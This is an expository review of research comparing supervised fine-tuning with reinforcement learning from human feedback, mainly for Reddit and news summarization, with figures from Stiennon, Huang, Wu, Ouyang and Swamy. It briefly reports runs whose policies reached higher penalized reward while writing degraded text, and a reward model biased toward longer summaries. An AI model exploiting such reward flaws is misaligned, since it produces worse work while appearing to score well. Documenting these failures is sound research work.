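Supervised training remains a common first stage before reinforcement learning, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that developers usually apply the two in sequence, although methods that mix them are spreading. Either the supervised or the pretrained model can still serve as the reference policy. Recent evidence on the best amount of supervised training comes mostly from tasks other than summarization, often ones where a program can check the answer. For detecting hateful memes, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports limited gains without a supervised stage, because the model has to learn the output format and the task at once. Too much supervised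 training can also hurt. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents that learned to navigate screens earned the highest rewards when reinforcement learning followed one pass of supervised training rather than two to five. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied a card game whose rules changed between training and testing. Reinforcement learning restored abilities lost during supervised training only when it started from an intermediate stage, where the model got some answers right and some wrong. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the stronger of two supervised models can perform much worse than the weaker one after identical reinforcement learning.

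Some reasoning models skip the supervised stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point for long, because the coefficient was only 0.001 and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, and added another round of supervised fine-tuning later.

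## How supervised summaries compared with human-feedback summaries

For the main evaluation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries, one from a model and one by the poster, and chose the better one. A model's score is the percentage of posts for which labelers chose its summary. A score of 50% means that labelers liked the model's summaries about as much as the posters' own.

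The supervised model with 13 billion parameters scored 43%, and the human-feedback model with 1.3 billion scored 61%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that labelers would prefer the smaller model's summary to the larger one's about 67% of the time. The human-feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters scored about 70%.

The project's own labelers, whose idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers' in 2019, again judged the summaries. The 77% agreement rate from 2020 covers only pairs of summaries written by one small supervised model. On the pairs in the main evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. If the remaining disagreement is mostly random, it moves every score closer to 50%, and the real differences between models are somewhat larger than the measured ones.

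Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. At 6.7 billion parameters, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the human-feedback summaries and 20% of the supervised summaries, compared with 23% of the summaries the posters wrote themselves.

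One of the paper's examples, which the researchers picked because it was short, shows what better coverage means. A 20-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, they will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and excited. The supervised summary mentions the beach, the recent meeting and his question about what to bring and do. It leaves out that this is his first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. The human-feedback summary includes those three details but omits the recent meeting, and it is only slightly longer, at 28 words against 25. Neither summary contains a false statement, so checking accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

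Copying does not explain the labelers' preference this time. Overlap with the post, measured by word pairs that appear in the same order in both texts, was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, 49% for the supervised model and 61% for the pretrained one. ROUGE scores were again slightly higher for the supervised models, even though labelers preferred the human-feedback summaries.

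### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then tested the Reddit-trained models on CNN/DM news articles without further training. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The table compares the average scores of the 6.7-billion-parameter models with those of the published highlights, lead-3, and T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on CNN/DM.

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall score |
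|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Published highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The human-feedback model came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Supervised training on Reddit did not help at this size. The supervised model scored lower than the pretrained model, although the pretrained model had a much longer prompt with examples. The human-feedback model scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised model with the same short prompt. At 1.3 billion parameters, the supervised model scored slightly higher than the pretrained model, 4.26 to 4.11.

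Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the human-feedback model would have done even better with longer summaries. Its score rose by 0.87 points per 100 extra characters. Extending that trend to 300 characters would give a score of about 6.3, well above that of the model trained on news. But the extrapolation is risky because the standard deviation of the model's summary lengths was only 30 characters, so it wrote almost no summaries near that length.

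Lead-3's first place raises doubts about using the highlights as a standard. The researchers checked a sample of 143 judgments and found 20 in which labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the highlights. In 13 of the 20, the highlights omitted a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article. Coming close to a model that imitates these highlights is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

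### Length and numerical precision

The human-feedback summaries of Reddit posts tended to be longer than the others, and a longer summary can cover more. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, removed about a third of the gap between the human-feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters and lowered the human-feedback model's score to about 65%. The regression assumes that extra length helps every model equally, but the researchers also compared quality at different lengths directly, and the human-feedback model beat the supervised one at every length.

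A bias in the reward model may explain some of the extra length. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, and asked others to choose between the old and new versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (the paper's main text says 63%).

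The lower numerical precision of the supervised models matters much less. It has a smaller effect than a 20% change in model size, so it cannot explain why the largest supervised model lost to a human-feedback model a tenth of its size.

### Unequal human effort

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of training drew on very different amounts of human work. The supervised model imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. The reward model learned from thousands of hours of judgments by paid labelers. The researchers trained and monitored these labelers and dismissed the weakest performers. The labelers also judged how well a summary would serve someone who could not read the post, whereas Reddit users write for people who have the post in front of them.

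The perfect scores suggest that this difference mattered a lot. The supervised model's summaries got perfect scores 20% of the time and the posters' own summaries 23%, so the model was already close to the standard of its examples. A model trained by imitation can exceed that standard, as T5 did on news, but better examples would probably have helped more than better imitation of the same ones. The 2020 results don't show whether the supervised model lost because imitation is a weak method or because Reddit summaries are weak examples.

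Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required labelers to spend about as much time writing good summaries as they spent giving feedback. They considered this prohibitively expensive, but still expected reward models to work better for tasks in which demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time.

### The same procedure with open models

Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the posters' summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the PPO models beat the supervised ones at every summary length. The advantage over the posters grew with length, which could mean that longer summaries were better or that GPT-3.5 is biased toward them.

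The work by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that the 2020 result did not depend on OpenAI's private models or code. It does not address the objection about human effort, because they used the same Reddit summaries and the comparisons OpenAI released.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs went badly wrong. Their policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and reached higher penalized rewards than the other runs, but they began running whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. The small reward models may have been the cause, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. In these experiments, human feedback beat supervised fine-tuning only when the reward model was good enough to stay reliable under optimization.

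Huang and colleagues also looked at which token the pretrained model would have chosen at each point in a finished summary. Most of its choices matched those of the fine-tuned models, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end. The researchers conclude that the ability to summarize arguably comes mostly from pretraining. If so, supervised training and human feedback both adjust a relatively small number of choices, though a few early tokens can determine what the rest of a summary is about.

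### Tests with hired writers

The closest thing to the missing test is in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize short passages of novels, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The same trained labelers wrote example summaries and compared the models' outputs, so differences in labelers' skill or instructions could not favor one method.

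To save labeler time, they tested the two methods only on the lowest level of the task, summarizing passages of about 600 tokens, with models of 6 billion parameters. They trained supervised models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained one human-feedback model starting from the 5,000-demonstration model, using about 5,000 comparisons, and another starting from the 10,000-demonstration model, using about 10,000.

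A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including reading the passage. A comparison took about 1.8 minutes, partly because labelers usually made three comparisons per passage. Multiplying these times by the number of labels gives the approximate hours in the table.

| Human-feedback training | Hours | Supervised training | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 690 | 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 | About equal |
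| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 | 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 | Human feedback clearly better |

With the same number of labels, human feedback matched supervised fine-tuning in the smaller test and beat it in the larger one, using about a third less labeler time in both. This is much stronger evidence for human feedback than the 2020 comparison, because low-quality Reddit summaries cannot explain it. It is also surprising, since a comparison provides at most one bit of information and a written summary may provide thousands. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to diminishing returns from imitation, with another 10,000 good summaries teaching the model relatively little after the first 10,000.

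The test covers one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning. Both human-feedback models were first trained on thousands of demonstrations, so the result is about how best to use additional labeler time after a supervised stage, not whether to skip that stage. Elsewhere in the project, Wu and colleagues tried starting new rounds of reinforcement learning from an earlier human-feedback policy, but one model began to open its summaries too often by saying that a character "reflects". They went back to starting each round from the latest supervised model, which was also the reference policy.

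Summaries by hired writers were also harder for the models to match. For 40 popular books from 2020, labelers read each book in full and wrote their own summaries. On average, these were much better than any model's, and only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Summarizing a whole book is far harder than summarizing a Reddit post, but the contrast shows that the meaning of "better than the human-written summary" depends heavily on who wrote it and why.

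*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, extended the approach from summarization to the many kinds of request that people sent to GPT-3. Its supervised stage used demonstrations by hired labelers for about 13,000 prompts, and its reward model was trained on rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised baseline's 73.4% of the time.

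Even with careful demonstrations, the supervised model did worse than the human-feedback model, but the human-feedback model also used more labeler time. It was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues did not use the ranking time to collect more demonstrations for the supervised baseline. They did check whether the preference was limited to labelers who had supplied training data, and found that labelers who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

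The paper also shows how much the choice of examples matters for imitation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred these models to the supervised baseline only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time. Replacing public datasets with demonstrations written for users' actual requests therefore made about as large a difference to labelers as adding human feedback did afterward. Part of that difference arose because the tasks in the public datasets were unlike most of what users asked for.

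### Why learning to judge can help

In the 2020 data, a reward model trained on human comparisons predicted labelers' choices between summaries better than a supervised model trained by imitation. A supervised model can be used as a judge by treating the summary it gives the higher probability as its choice. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, this rule matched labelers' choices 54% of the time, slightly less often than picking the longer summary did (57%). The reward model of the same size matched them 70% of the time, about as often as two labelers matched each other.

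Judging summaries by their total probability penalizes longer ones, because each extra token lowers the total. Still, the reward model started as a copy of a supervised model, and training on comparisons made it far better at judging summaries. It also learned to detect a kind of error that the supervised loss weights no more heavily than any other. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

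A developer could train the policy directly on the comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) does, so a good reward model does not by itself explain the need for reinforcement learning. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so training one first might seem pointless. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods produce the same policy under idealized conditions, including perfect optimization and a set of possible reward models that corresponds exactly to the set of possible policies.

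They then compared the two routes on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models and OpenAI's 2020 human comparisons. Both routes started from the same supervised model and optimized it with DPO. In the direct route, they trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the other, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to score 25 new summaries of each post from the policy, and then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a pair. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

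Training through the reward model beat direct training by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant when Swamy and colleagues used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A second pass of direct training did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy generated new summaries barely improved the results, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples simply made optimization easier. The experiment compares two ways of turning preferences into a better policy, so it does not show how preferences compare with demonstrations.

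Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. Limited data is enough for a model to learn a simple judging rule, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by that rule, while direct training has to search among all possible policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

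If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this first with two-word summaries, where going through the reward model improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, and found no improvement. To predict ROUGE-L perfectly, a judge would have to encode the human-written summary for every post, and a model that encoded those summaries could simply write them out.
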